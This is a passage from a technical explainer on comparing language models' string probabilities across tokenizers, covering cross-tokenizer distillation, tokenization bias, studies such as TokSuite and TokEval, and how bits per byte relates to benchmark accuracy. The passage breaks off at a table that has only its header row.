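| " in" | " in" | 0.60 | " in" | 0.60 |
| " New York" | " New York" | 0.05 | " New" + " York" | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 |

E's total is 8.38 bits and F's is 9.12, the same as scoring the whole string would give. Scoring by span also shows that the entire difference comes from " New York".

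A and B pass this test because both give the span " Canberra" a probability of 0.30. The method runs each model only once on the text, so it takes less compute than an exact conversion to bytes. But it can't locate differences within a span, and its resolution depends on the pair of models. Adding a third tokenizer can remove shared boundaries and merge spans, so an average per span isn't comparable between different groups of models.

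To get a divergence from each span, ALM compares two outcomes, the span that actually occurs and everything else. Take A and the variant of B that prefers Canterbury, which give " Canberra" 0.30 and 0.01:

0.30 × log₂(0.30 / 0.01) + 0.70 × log₂(0.70 / 0.99) ≈ 1.12 bits

The full divergence over the five cities is 1.26 bits. The two-outcome value is 0.14 bits lower because combining the other four cities into one outcome hides that the variant moved the probability to Canterbury in particular. The appendix of *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* proves that the two-outcome value is a lower bound on the full divergence, as in this example, although the paper's main text calls it an upper bound.

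Later distillation papers criticize ALM for reducing each span to a single number. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) points out that the student can't learn from such a number which of its own tokens should become more likely. This limits training, but an evaluator who already knows the right answer needs only that answer's probability.

The more serious problem for an evaluator is that two models' probabilities for text ending at a shared boundary can cover different sets of strings. For example, B's probability for " Can" includes the longer names, but the probability from a model with a separate token for each name does not. ALM therefore applies the numerator of Pimentel and Meister's correction, the probability that a new word starts next, at the end of each span.

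The correction improved distillation, raising Gemma 2's average score from 54.1 to 55.5 when the researchers moved the model to another tokenizer. But the correction covers only the end of a span. The tokens before the span can also hint at what comes next, as in the prompt-ending problem, and ALM does not correct that bias.

ALM also skips every span where the teacher assigns a probability below 0.1 to a new word starting right after it. This makes little difference to a student that trains on millions of other spans. An evaluator who followed the same rule would leave out part of the text based on one model's predictions, and the result could change if the two models swapped roles.

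### What distillation and ensembling tolerate

These methods can work despite mapping errors that would ruin a measurement, because training has other sources of information. FuseLLM gives ordinary next-token prediction 90% of the weight in its training objective and the matched distributions 10%. If the mapping moves probability from " Iran" to " Iraq", the training text still contains the right word. A measurement based on the mapping has no second source to correct the error.

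Researchers also judge distillation by how well the student performs afterwards, and a flawed match can still improve that. It doesn't always do so. In the ALM experiments, the researchers distilled a mathematics model with eight billion parameters into a version of Gemma with two billion:

| Training method | Average on two mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the training texts alone | 51.7 |
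| With edit-distance mapping | 49.8 |
| With a learned projection between the models (DSKD) | 50.3 |
| With ALM | 53.3 |

The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so the edit-distance mapping and the learned projection did no better than plain fine-tuning, and possibly worse. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple method based on byte probabilities was competitive with more complicated alignments, but that no method improved every task. The paper still considers distillation across tokenizers an open problem.

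Developers can also choose settings that make training work better but distort the probabilities. In its main experiments, ALM raises span probabilities to the power of 1/100 before comparing them. This turns 0.30 and 0.01 into about 0.99 and 0.95, so a thirtyfold difference almost disappears.

*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes EVA, an ensemble method that combines models with different vocabularies and drops any model whose most probable token isn't among the top candidates of at least one other model. This may protect the ensemble from a bad prediction or a bad token match, but in a test of knowledge, the dropped model could be the only one that predicts the correct answer.

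Many researchers who combine models accept that alignment is imperfect. *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (2025) warns that aligning vocabularies "is bound to introduce noise". *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) avoids the problem by first converting its models to operate on bytes.

Wan and colleagues, who developed FuseLLM, used bits per byte rather than their own token mapping to test whether FuseLLM had improved on the same kinds of text where the other source models were better than Llama 2. They chose bits per byte explicitly to reduce the effect of the different tokenizers.

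### Giving every model the same vocabulary

Developers can avoid these problems by training every model with the same tokenizer, which is why *Paloma* can use per-token perplexity as its main score. *Paloma* lists questions about training that such comparisons can answer, including which corpus gives the best results and how performance changes with scale. But this approach doesn't help an evaluator compare existing models that use different tokenizers.

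An existing model can switch to a new tokenizer, but it needs new parameters for the new tokens. Each token has an input embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when the model reads it, and an output embedding, the list of numbers used to compute its score. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to generate both. The hypernetwork splits each new token with the old tokenizer, looks up the old embeddings of the pieces, and combines them into embeddings for the new token. To give B a token for " Canberra", it would start from the embeddings of " Can" and "berra".

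The rest of the model stays the same, but its answers can change a great deal. The ALM researchers trained such a hypernetwork for Gemma 2 2B with their own objective and moved the model to three other tokenizers without any further training:

| Tokenizer | MMLU | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-2 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral v2 | 38.5 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3 | 38.6 | 51.9 |

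An evaluator who used the Llama 3 version to compare Gemma with Llama would underestimate the original Gemma's MMLU score by 18 points, because the conversion lowered the score.

Further training recovers much of the loss. In another experiment, the same researchers moved Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B to the tokenizer of Qwen2, using each original model as the teacher for its own converted version. Their scores before and after were:

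| Benchmark | Gemma, original | Llama, original | Gemma, converted | Llama, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 79.6 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.4 | 43.9 | 49.0 | 45.6 |
| MMLU | 56.9 | 62.4 | 53.6 | 61.6 |
| AGIEval, Chinese | 30.7 | 40.2 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Average of seven | 58.0 | 59.3 | 55.1 | 58.6 |

The converted models share a vocabulary, so an evaluator can compare their token probabilities directly. But the conversion affected the two models differently. Llama's lead in the average grew from 1.3 points to 3.5, while its lead on the Chinese questions shrank from 9.5 points to 1.7. Both models trained on the same instruction data during the conversion, and that training may have changed them in other ways.

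Newer methods convert models with less computation. *TokAlign++* (2026) replaces the vocabulary of a Pythia model with Gemma's by matching new tokens to old ones based on how they are used in text. The matching takes less than two hours on a server without GPUs, compared with 661 GPU hours to train a hypernetwork for the same model. The converted model may still behave differently from the original, so an evaluator would have to test both on the same questions. For Gemma and Llama, this test would have shown that Gemma's 2.7-point lead on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, became a 0.5-point deficit after conversion.

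## Does the tokenizer change what the model learned?

Scoring whole strings, summing over tokenizations and converting to bytes are all meant to compute the probability that a model gives a string. We defined models A and B to agree on that probability, but two real models that differ only in their tokenizers may not. The tokenizer determines which sequences the network trains on, and a network that always reads " Canberra" as one token may learn to predict it better than a network that always reads " Can" + "berra". That difference would still be there in an exact score, and no conversion could remove it.

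Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, call this difference tokenization bias. They measure one kind, the rise in a string's probability when the string has its own vocabulary entry.

They first prove what happens at two extremes. If training always produced a perfect model, the effect would be zero, because the true probability of a string doesn't depend on how it is split. In a uniform model, the effect is at least about log V, because splitting a string adds at least one token and each token has probability 1/V. This is the same starting advantage that Schaeffer and Koyejo found in bits per byte. Trained models fall somewhere in between, so the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment.

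### Comparing strings on either side of the cutoff

Comparing a model's predictions on strings inside and outside its vocabulary doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. Byte-pair encoding picks frequent strings for the vocabulary, so a model would predict those strings better even if tokenization had no effect. Giving one model the same string in two tokenizations doesn't isolate the effect either, because the model trained on only one of them.

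Lesci and colleagues use a regression discontinuity instead, a method from economics for rules with an arbitrary threshold. If a scholarship goes to everyone who scores at least 80 on a test, students with 79 and 81 are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in later income at 80 is probably due to the scholarship. Byte-pair encoding has a similar threshold in the vocabulary size that the developer chose in advance. The procedure has four steps:

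1. Train a tokenizer with 320,000 entries and keep only the first 32,000 as the vocabulary. The rest of the list shows which strings would have come next.
2. Train a language model with that vocabulary.
3. Take the strings ranked within a window of 5,000 around the cutoff. For each one, average the log probability that the model gives it wherever it occurs in held-out text. If the string is not in the vocabulary, add up the log probabilities of its tokens.
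4. Fit a straight line to these averages by rank, with a jump allowed at the cutoff. The size of the jump is the estimated effect.

For a model with 57 million parameters, the average log probability was −7.72 nats just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside it. The jump of 2.88 nats means that a string with its own token is about 17 times as probable as it would be without one.

| Model, vocabulary of 32,000 | Effect in nats | Effect in bits | Factor |
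|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | at least 10.4 | at least 15.0 | at least 32,000 |
| 57 million parameters, byte-pair encoding | 2.88 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| 57 million parameters, WordPiece | 2.51 | 3.6 | 12.3 |
| 850 million parameters, byte-pair encoding | about 1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the table, the effect seems to fade as models get larger, but most of the drop came between the smallest model and the one with 340 million parameters, and the two larger models differed little. More training didn't remove the effect. In the smallest model, it dropped sharply during the first 2,000 of 50,000 steps and then slowly grew, and in the largest it showed no decline. Three sizes are too few to tell whether a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would still have an effect of 1 nat, and all the models were trained mainly on English text.

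The estimate also counts only the canonical tokenization of each string, so part of the gap could be probability that the model assigns to other tokenizations of the split strings. This is unlikely to explain much of the largest effect. To account for all 2.88 nats, noncanonical tokenizations would need to hold about 94% of a typical split string's probability. Even 1 nat would require 63%, far above what Chirkova and colleagues measured for most words.

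### What the effect does to one name

Suppose two small models have the same network and the same training text, but only the first has a token for " Canberra". If it gives the name a probability of 0.30 after our prompt, the estimated effects imply these values for the second model:

| " Canberra" | Probability | Bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.19 |
| Split, with the effect at 850 million parameters | 0.11 | 3.18 | 0.35 |
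| Split, with the effect at 57 million parameters | 0.017 | 5.89 | 0.65 |

An evaluator who compared 0.30 with 0.017 would conclude that the second model had barely learned the capital of Australia, even though both models read the same sentences about it. If " Sydney" is a single token with probability 0.35 in both models, it is slightly more probable than " Canberra" in the first model and about 21 times as probable in the second.

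This is close to a worst case, because the 2.88 nats are an average over ordinary contexts, most of which gave little hint of the string. Even the strings inside the cutoff had an average log probability equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 2,250. A direct question about a well-known fact gives a much stronger hint. A model that assigns a single-token answer a probability of 0.95 might assign the split version 0.90, but the study did not estimate the penalty separately for such cases. Lesci and colleagues found that probabilities vary more from context to context for strings outside the vocabulary, so the penalty is probably uneven.

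The effect is also an average over strings near the vocabulary cutoff. Almost every large vocabulary includes very common names as single tokens, and none includes very rare ones. The effect is most likely to influence a comparison between two models for moderately common names, which one tokenizer keeps whole and the other splits.

### Training the same model with many tokenizers

A regression discontinuity infers what another tokenizer would have done. With enough compute, researchers can train the other models and look.

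Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models for *TokSuite*, each with about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The models use the tokenizers of well-known systems, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and the byte-level ByT5. They have the same architecture and were trained on the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi text. They also share starting weights, and a token that appears in two vocabularies starts with the same embedding in both models.

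The main test uses 40 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", that most of the models answer correctly. Native speakers translated the questions and made realistic changes to them, such as typos, missing accents or letters typed on a foreign keyboard. A model's score is the share of its original accuracy that it loses, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.25.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Average loss | Loss on decorative Unicode letters |
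|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

XGLM's result in the last column arises because its tokenizer converts decorative letters to plain ones, so the model receives nearly the original question. TokenMonster's lead is harder to interpret. Its vocabulary comes from English text only, and Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer does well because it tends to split a word the same way wherever the word appears. But its accuracy on the unaltered questions was lower, so it had less accuracy to lose before falling to chance.

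Token healing and byte-level probabilities gave only limited improvement on this benchmark, so most of the losses come from how the models process the text, not from how the evaluator reads their output. Increasing model size didn't help much either. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, respectively.

*TokSuite* provides less evidence about which facts a model learns. The researchers chose questions that nearly all the models could answer, and they trained each model on the same number of tokens, which meant different amounts of text. The ByT5 model read about 100 GB and the Gemma 2 model about 471 GB, so the Gemma 2 model saw more statements of any given fact. They argue that using equal text would have meant training some models for many more steps than others. When they trained four models on equal text as a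 check, they found that the amount of text affected accuracy on the unaltered questions but didn't explain the differences in robustness.

On standard benchmarks, the best tokenizer depends on the test. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) reports English scores for the same 14 models. On ANALOGICAL, 12 of them scored between 75% and 82%, while the model using TokenMonster scored 70% and the one using multilingual BERT's tokenizer scored 36%. Chance is 25%. The model using GPT-2's tokenizer came 11th on ANALOGICAL but first, with 24%, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

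#### Smaller differences between similar tokenizers

The *TokSuite* tokenizers differ in many ways at once. Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, built most of her own so that she could vary one design choice at a time. She trained models with 1.27 billion parameters under 46 tokenizer configurations, 44 of them custom, with vocabularies of about 128,000 entries. The custom tokenizers differ in their algorithm, their training text and their rules for splitting text before merging. (*Tokenizer ablations*, the release of the models behind this and related work, now lists 220 models and 94 tokenizers.)

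Meister also retrained five configurations with different random seeds, which gives a better measure of seed noise than any other comparison in this section. On held-out text from the training mixture, bits per byte varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.00109. The 20 best custom tokenizers ranged from 0.7116 to 0.7185 bits per byte, a spread of 0.0069, or about six standard deviations. But most neighbours in the ranking were less than one standard deviation apart, so their order is mostly noise.

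Two models can have almost the same average over a text and still differ noticeably on particular names, so these small differences are compatible with the 2.88 nats for a single string. Over 1,000 bytes of text, 0.0069 bits per byte adds up to about 7 bits. If five names in that text each took 1.44 bits more to encode, which is the effect at 850 million parameters, they would account for the whole difference.

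The choice of test text can also reverse the result. One of Meister's tokenizers was trained on English and five other languages, while the model was trained on English and 30 others. This tokenizer had the lowest bits per byte of her main group on the validation text, which is mostly English. The ordering reversed when she weighted all 31 languages equally. On a set of 215 languages, most of them absent from the model's training data, the same tokenizer was again the best of the byte-pair tokenizers.

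Meister attributes the last result to how each vocabulary splits an unfamiliar language. A narrow vocabulary splits it into very short pieces, and the model spreads its probability widely over them. A broader vocabulary produces longer tokens that resemble words from languages the model was trained on, which leads it to make confident wrong predictions. These add more bits to the score than predictions that spread the probability widely. The narrow-vocabulary model's lower score on unseen languages therefore reflects better-calibrated uncertainty rather than knowledge of those languages.

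Better prediction didn't always come with better task scores either. The Unigram method builds a tokenizer by starting with many candidate tokens and removing the least useful. Models with Unigram tokenizers predicted text in the 215 languages worse than models with any of the byte-pair tokenizers (2.666 to 2.687 bits per byte, against 2.618 to 2.657). Yet they had some of the highest scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical English sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

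#### English and translation at two sizes

Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, asked whether the effect of a tokenizer persists as models grow. They trained models at about 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters with six existing tokenizers, all on the same mostly English text. They then tested them on English multiple-choice questions and, after fine-tuning, on translation between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. Higher is better for reasoning, and lower is better for the translation errors:

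| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Reasoning, 350M | Reasoning, 2.7B | Translation errors, 350M | Translation errors, 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 32,000 | 48.0 | 54.7 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 49.0 | 55.3 | 14.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | 48.8 | 55.6 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| Falcon | 65,000 | 48.7 | 56.3 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 48.9 | 55.9 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Aya 23 | 256,000 | 49.2 | 56.0 | 8.7 | 6.8 |

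In English, the rankings at the two sizes agreed little. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33 for multiple choice and −0.07 for summarization, and neither value was statistically significant. In translation it was 0.87, and only Falcon and GPT-4 changed places. The small model with Aya 23's tokenizer translated better than the large model with GPT-2's.

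A bigger vocabulary also adds parameters. The "350M" model has 566 million parameters with Aya 23's tokenizer and 356 million with GPT-2's. The extra parameters could explain part of the Aya 23 version's lead, but not the whole pattern, since the models with Phi-3-mini's tokenizer were the smallest and still came second in translation at both sizes.

Lotz and colleagues trained each model only once, so small gaps in English may be noise. Their benchmarks average over many questions, so effects on individual English names could still be large. Their result suggests that the tokenizer matters more when an evaluator asks about a fact in Russian or Chinese than in English, at least for models trained mostly on English.

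### How byte and subword models distribute the loss

Tokenization differs most between models that read bytes and models that read subwords, the usual tokens of several bytes. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared transformers of both kinds at several sizes and found that the loss is far more uneven in the byte model. Many bytes have almost no loss, while a few near the start of a word or word part have a very high loss.

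Most of this difference comes from the unit of measurement. A subword model gives one loss for a whole token, so the researchers divide it evenly among the token's bytes. For " Canberra", with the same probabilities in every model, the losses in bits are:

| Byte | space | C | a | n | b | e | r | r | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, one token | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
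| Model B, two tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Byte model | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1.74 bits. Averaging the byte model's losses over A's single token would make the last row identical to the first. Wang and colleagues did this with their billion-parameter models, using the subword model's token boundaries, and it removed most of the difference between the two distributions.

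Other differences between these models remain after any averaging. On CUTE, a test of manipulating the letters in words, the byte model scored 99.6% and the subword model 76.4% at one billion parameters. At three billion, the scores were 99.9% and 80.8%. The subword model has to learn the spelling of its tokens indirectly, and tripling the size of both models narrowed the gap by less than a fifth.

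Whether byte or subword models predict text better in general depends on what the researchers hold equal. Wang and colleagues found that byte models had lower bits per byte at equal parameter counts, but subword models did at equal training compute. Marathe and colleagues found that byte models did better at equal compute, but they compared networks of one size, while Wang and colleagues chose the best size for each compute budget.

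Compute seems to matter more here than the use of bytes. When Wang and colleagues ran the subword model's layers four times, most of its disadvantage in bits per byte disappeared. The byte models also used two training techniques that the standard subword models did not, so the comparison can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

### A bias to correct or a property to report

When a name gets a lower probability from a model whose tokenizer splits it, an evaluator can treat the difference as measurement error. Both models may have read the same facts, and splitting the name would not change the probability a perfect model gives it, so the score seems to penalize one model for its vocabulary. On this view, a fair comparison would estimate the penalty and remove it.

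Nobody can estimate this effect for a given name, because the jump at the cutoff is an average over thousands of strings. The jump also varies with the model's size and vocabulary, so adding 1 nat to every split name would overcorrect some and undercorrect others. Estimating the jump for a released model also requires the list of tokens that just missed its vocabulary. Developers rarely publish that list, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models.

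If an evaluator estimates the penalty by comparing two released models on names that only one of them splits, the estimate can also include differences in what the models learned. Developers often train the tokenizer and the model on similar text, so a name probably appeared more often in the training data of the model that has a token for it. Some of that model's advantage is then real knowledge, and a correction based on the estimate would remove it.

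The alternative is to treat the lower probability as a fact about the model. A model that assigns " Canberra" a probability of 0.017 writes the name in 1.7% of samples, and its users get those answers whatever the cause. The results on spelling and translation support this view because they concern what the models can do, not just how an evaluator scores them.

The second view is more defensible for comparing released models, because the uncorrected string probability describes behaviour that anyone can check by sampling, while a corrected one describes a model that doesn't exist. The first view suits a developer who wants to know which of two training corpora a model learns more facts from, but that developer can avoid the need for a correction by training both models with the same tokenizer.

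The uncorrected score doesn't show why one model is ahead, but counting the tokens in each answer gives a partial check. Suppose one model leads by 2 bits on names that are single tokens only in its vocabulary, but has no lead on names that both models keep whole or both split. Its lead then comes from its vocabulary or from having read those names more often, so it is weak evidence that the model knows more facts in general.

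## Does a higher probability mean that a model knows more?

Two more invented models, G and H, get the prompt "The capital of Australia is". G gives " Canberra" a probability of 0.30 and " Sydney" 0.35, as A and B did. H gives " Canberra" only 0.06 and " Sydney" 0.04, because it puts most of its probability on words such as " a" and " located". G's probability for the right answer is five times H's, but on a test with the two cities as options, G picks Sydney and H picks Canberra.

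Both models' numbers are exact string probabilities, so a better conversion between tokenizers would not show which model knows the capital. The probability of an answer depends on several things, and how the model divides probability between Canberra and Sydney is only one of them.

### Format, decision and rendering

For a question with fixed options, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of the right answer into three terms. The format term is the cost of giving one of the offered answers at all. The decision term is the cost of choosing the right one, and the rendering term is the cost of spelling it in the scored wording. By the chain rule,

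−log₂ p(scored answer) = −log₂ p(any offered answer) − log₂ p(right option | any offered answer) − log₂ p(scored wording | right option)

with every probability also conditional on the prompt. For the two models, this gives:

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| " Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| " Sydney" | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Anything else | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Format term | 0.62 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Decision term | 1.12 bits | 0.74 bits |
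| Total cost of " Canberra" | 1.74 bits | 4.06 bits |
| Chosen option | " Sydney" | " Canberra" |

The format term doesn't affect the result of a test based only on which option is more probable, because it adds the same number of bits to every option. With two options, a model passes the test exactly when its decision term is below 1 bit. G's total is 2.32 bits lower than H's, but all of that advantage comes from the format term.

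The rendering term is zero here because each option has only one accepted wording. Suppose that H gives " the city of Canberra" a probability of 0.02 and the test accepts that wording too. The format term then falls to 3.06 bits and the decision term to 0.58, while the rendering term for " Canberra" rises to 0.42. The total is still 4.06 bits.

The format term can also reflect what a model knows. If G's predictions match A's, the 0.35 that G puts on "anything else" goes to Melbourne, Canterbury and Canning, which are all wrong, whereas H's format term comes mostly from words that could begin a true sentence. Adding Melbourne to the options would move 0.30 bits from G's format term to its decision term without any change to G, so the split depends on which options are listed.

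With more than two options, even the decision term doesn't determine accuracy. If a model divides its probability among four options as 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and the first option is correct, its decision term is 1.32 bits and it answers correctly. A model that divides its probability as 0.40, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05 has the same decision term but answers incorrectly, because it gives the second option the highest probability.

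Untrained models are an extreme case. On MMLU, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that a uniform model with about 39,000 tokens needs 95.5 bits for the format of the average right answer and 40.0 for the decision. A model that divided its probability equally among the four options would need only 2 bits for the decision. The uniform model needs more because each extra token adds about 15 bits, so it gives much more probability to whichever option has the fewest tokens. Expanding the vocabulary to about a million tokens adds 27.8 bits to the total, 20.0 of them in the format term, and accuracy stays at chance.

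Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a score of a model's distribution over exact strings cannot reward accurate probabilities without also penalizing differences in wording. Suppose one model gives " Canberra" 0.06 and " the city of Canberra" 0.02, and another has the two numbers reversed. A test that accepts both wordings gives the models the same result. A score that is best only for the true distribution of strings must distinguish them, because at least one has the wrong frequencies. Bits per byte is such a score, so it must also penalize differences in wording.

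### Bits per byte and task scores when only the tokenizer changes

How much this matters depends on which terms vary between real models. Schaeffer and Koyejo used the models from Meister's *TokEval* work, which have the same layers and training documents but use 85 different tokenizers. They compared each model's bits per byte with its score on four benchmarks: BLiMP for English grammar, GSM8K for grade-school mathematics, and MBPP and HumanEval for programming. They measured bits per byte on each benchmark's own problems and reference answers so that both measures covered the same material.

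In the table below, a negative correlation means that models with lower bits per byte tend to score higher. The first column gives ordinary (Pearson) correlations, and the next two give rank correlations with bits per byte measured on other text. The last column is the strongest correlation that random variation between training runs would allow in the first column:

| Benchmark | Benchmark's own text | Held-out training mixture | Multilingual text | Limit set by noise |
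|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.02 | +0.11 | +0.31 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | −0.22 | −0.16 | +0.36 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | −0.30 | −0.65 | −0.14 | 0.66 |

On the benchmarks' own text, the strongest correlation explains less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise in the scores can't fully explain why the correlations are so weak, because each one is less than half the maximum that the noise allows. BLiMP has the least noisy scores but the weakest correlation.

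Limisiewicz defends bits per byte as an early indicator when it is measured on the training mixture. The GSM8K results give this some support. The rank correlation between that measurement and the GSM8K score is −0.65, about as strong as the noise permits. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that this can't show how well a model predicts GSM8K answers, since the rank correlation is only −0.22 for the same tokenizers when bits per byte is measured on the GSM8K text itself. That objection may not matter to a developer who only wants to forecast the score. But bits per byte on the training mixture is a poor guide to the other three benchmarks, and on multilingual text the models with worse bits per byte did better on BLiMP and MBPP.

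To find out which term the tokenizer affects, they scored 16 models from *TokSuite* and 33 from *TokEval* on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Each option was a single string, so the rendering term was zero and they could compute the decision and format terms exactly. They then fitted a line to show how the decision term changes with bits per byte across tokenizers. A slope of 1 would mean that the whole difference lies in the decision term, and a slope of 0 would mean that it lies in the format term.

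| Benchmark | TokSuite, letters | TokEval, letters | TokSuite, answer text | TokEval, answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| HellaSwag | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| GPQA | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

All 16 slopes are below one half. If one *TokEval* tokenizer gives 0.10 more bits per byte than another on MMLU answer texts, its decision term is typically 0.008 higher, so most of the difference does not affect which option the model picks.

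The results for letters are less informative. All of these models have around a billion parameters and do no better than chance on lettered questions, so their decision terms stay close to the surprisal of a random guess whatever the tokenizer. A model that can use the letters might behave differently. The answer-text results are more informative on ARC-Easy, where the decision term tracks accuracy much better than total surprisal does. Across the 24 *TokEval* tokenizers, its rank correlation with accuracy is −0.89, compared with −0.37 for the total. On MMLU, the two correlations are about the same (−0.43 and −0.47).

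HellaSwag has the highest slope in *TokEval* because people wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. As models get better at predicting human writing, they raise the probability of the correct endings more than that of the wrong ones, so their decision terms improve along with their bits per byte.

### Why the link looks strong across released models

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks. The general-purpose models had between 6 and 72 billion parameters, came from several developers, and differed in their tokenizers and training data. For knowledge and common sense, code, and mathematics, they separately measured each model's bits per character on recent text that it was unlikely to have seen. They gave every model the same context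 of 1,900 tokens, since a longer context makes text easier to predict.

In each area, the correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was about −0.95. For knowledge and common sense, the text came from web pages, and the average covered five benchmarks, including MMLU and TriviaQA.

This result is compatible with the weak correlations in *TokEval*. As with the unigram-normalized loss, pooling models of different sizes strengthens the correlation, because larger models tend to do better on both measures. The *TokEval* models have the same layers and were trained on the same documents, which removes most of the differences in ability that would make the two measures correlate.

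A simple calculation shows how large the effect of pooling can be. Suppose that bits per byte is the sum of two unrelated parts. One part reflects the model's general ability and completely determines its task score, and the other comes from the tokenizer and has no effect on the score. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two parts, the strength of the correlation is

σ₁ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

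When the tokenizer part varies a third as much as the ability part, the correlation has a strength of 0.95. Among models of equal ability, the ability part doesn't vary, so σ₁ and the correlation are both 0. A strong correlation across many models therefore does not rule out tokenizer effects that could reverse the order of two models with similar ability.

Huang and colleagues also left out poorly trained models, whose scores are noisy, and averaged over several benchmarks. Both choices are reasonable for their question, but they make the correlation stronger than an evaluator should expect for one benchmark or one fact. If the gap in bits per character between two models is as large as the usual gap between a small and a large model of the same family, the one with the lower value probably knows more. A difference of 1% between models with different tokenizers is much weaker evidence.

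Schaeffer and Koyejo suggest a deeper reason, conjecturing that compression tracks ability only in models already close to the true distribution of text, and that weaker models should be judged by whether they can tell right continuations from plausible wrong ones. The two sets of results don't test this conjecture, because the wider range of models is enough to explain the stronger correlation.

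### Competition between wordings

A model can split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, so a low probability for one wording doesn't always mean that the model favours a different answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is right, but a model that knows this may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" can then get a lower probability than "Puddle".

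The same thing happens with factual questions. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" got the higher probability, even though GPT-3's knowledge of population had not changed.

H can make this mistake too. If it gave " Sydney" a probability of 0.07, " Canberra" 0.06 and " the city of Canberra" 0.02, " Sydney" would be the most probable single string, even though the two wordings for Canberra add up to 0.08. Summing over the tokenizations of " Canberra" would still leave out the 0.02, because " the city of Canberra" is a different string.

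*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which alternative wordings of the answers can't change which option ranks first. If the total probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, adding all of it to the second option would still leave that option behind the first. G has 0.35 outside the options and a gap of 0.05, so it doesn't meet the condition. A model with " Canberra" at 0.65 and " Sydney" at 0.30 would meet it, with 0.05 outside the options and a gap of 0.35. An evaluator can check the condition using only the option probabilities, without listing synonyms.

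*Inside-Out* (2025) sets a stricter standard. A model must score every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, including different phrasings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City". With " Sydney" at its original 0.04, H meets this standard for " Canberra" but not for " the city of Canberra", which has 0.02. *Inside-Out* also defines knowledge relative to a scoring method, so a model can know a fact under one method but not under another.

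#### Dividing by the probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition between wordings with a version of the PMI score described earlier. They found that the estimates GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave for an answer's probability in isolation varied widely, so they replaced a general prompt with a short string that suits the task. For a question about causes, such as why a bar closed, that string is "because".

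These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in percent of questions answered correctly. The first column of scores picks the option with the highest probability when the model doesn't see the question:

| Benchmark | Chance | Without the question | Total probability | Per-token average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
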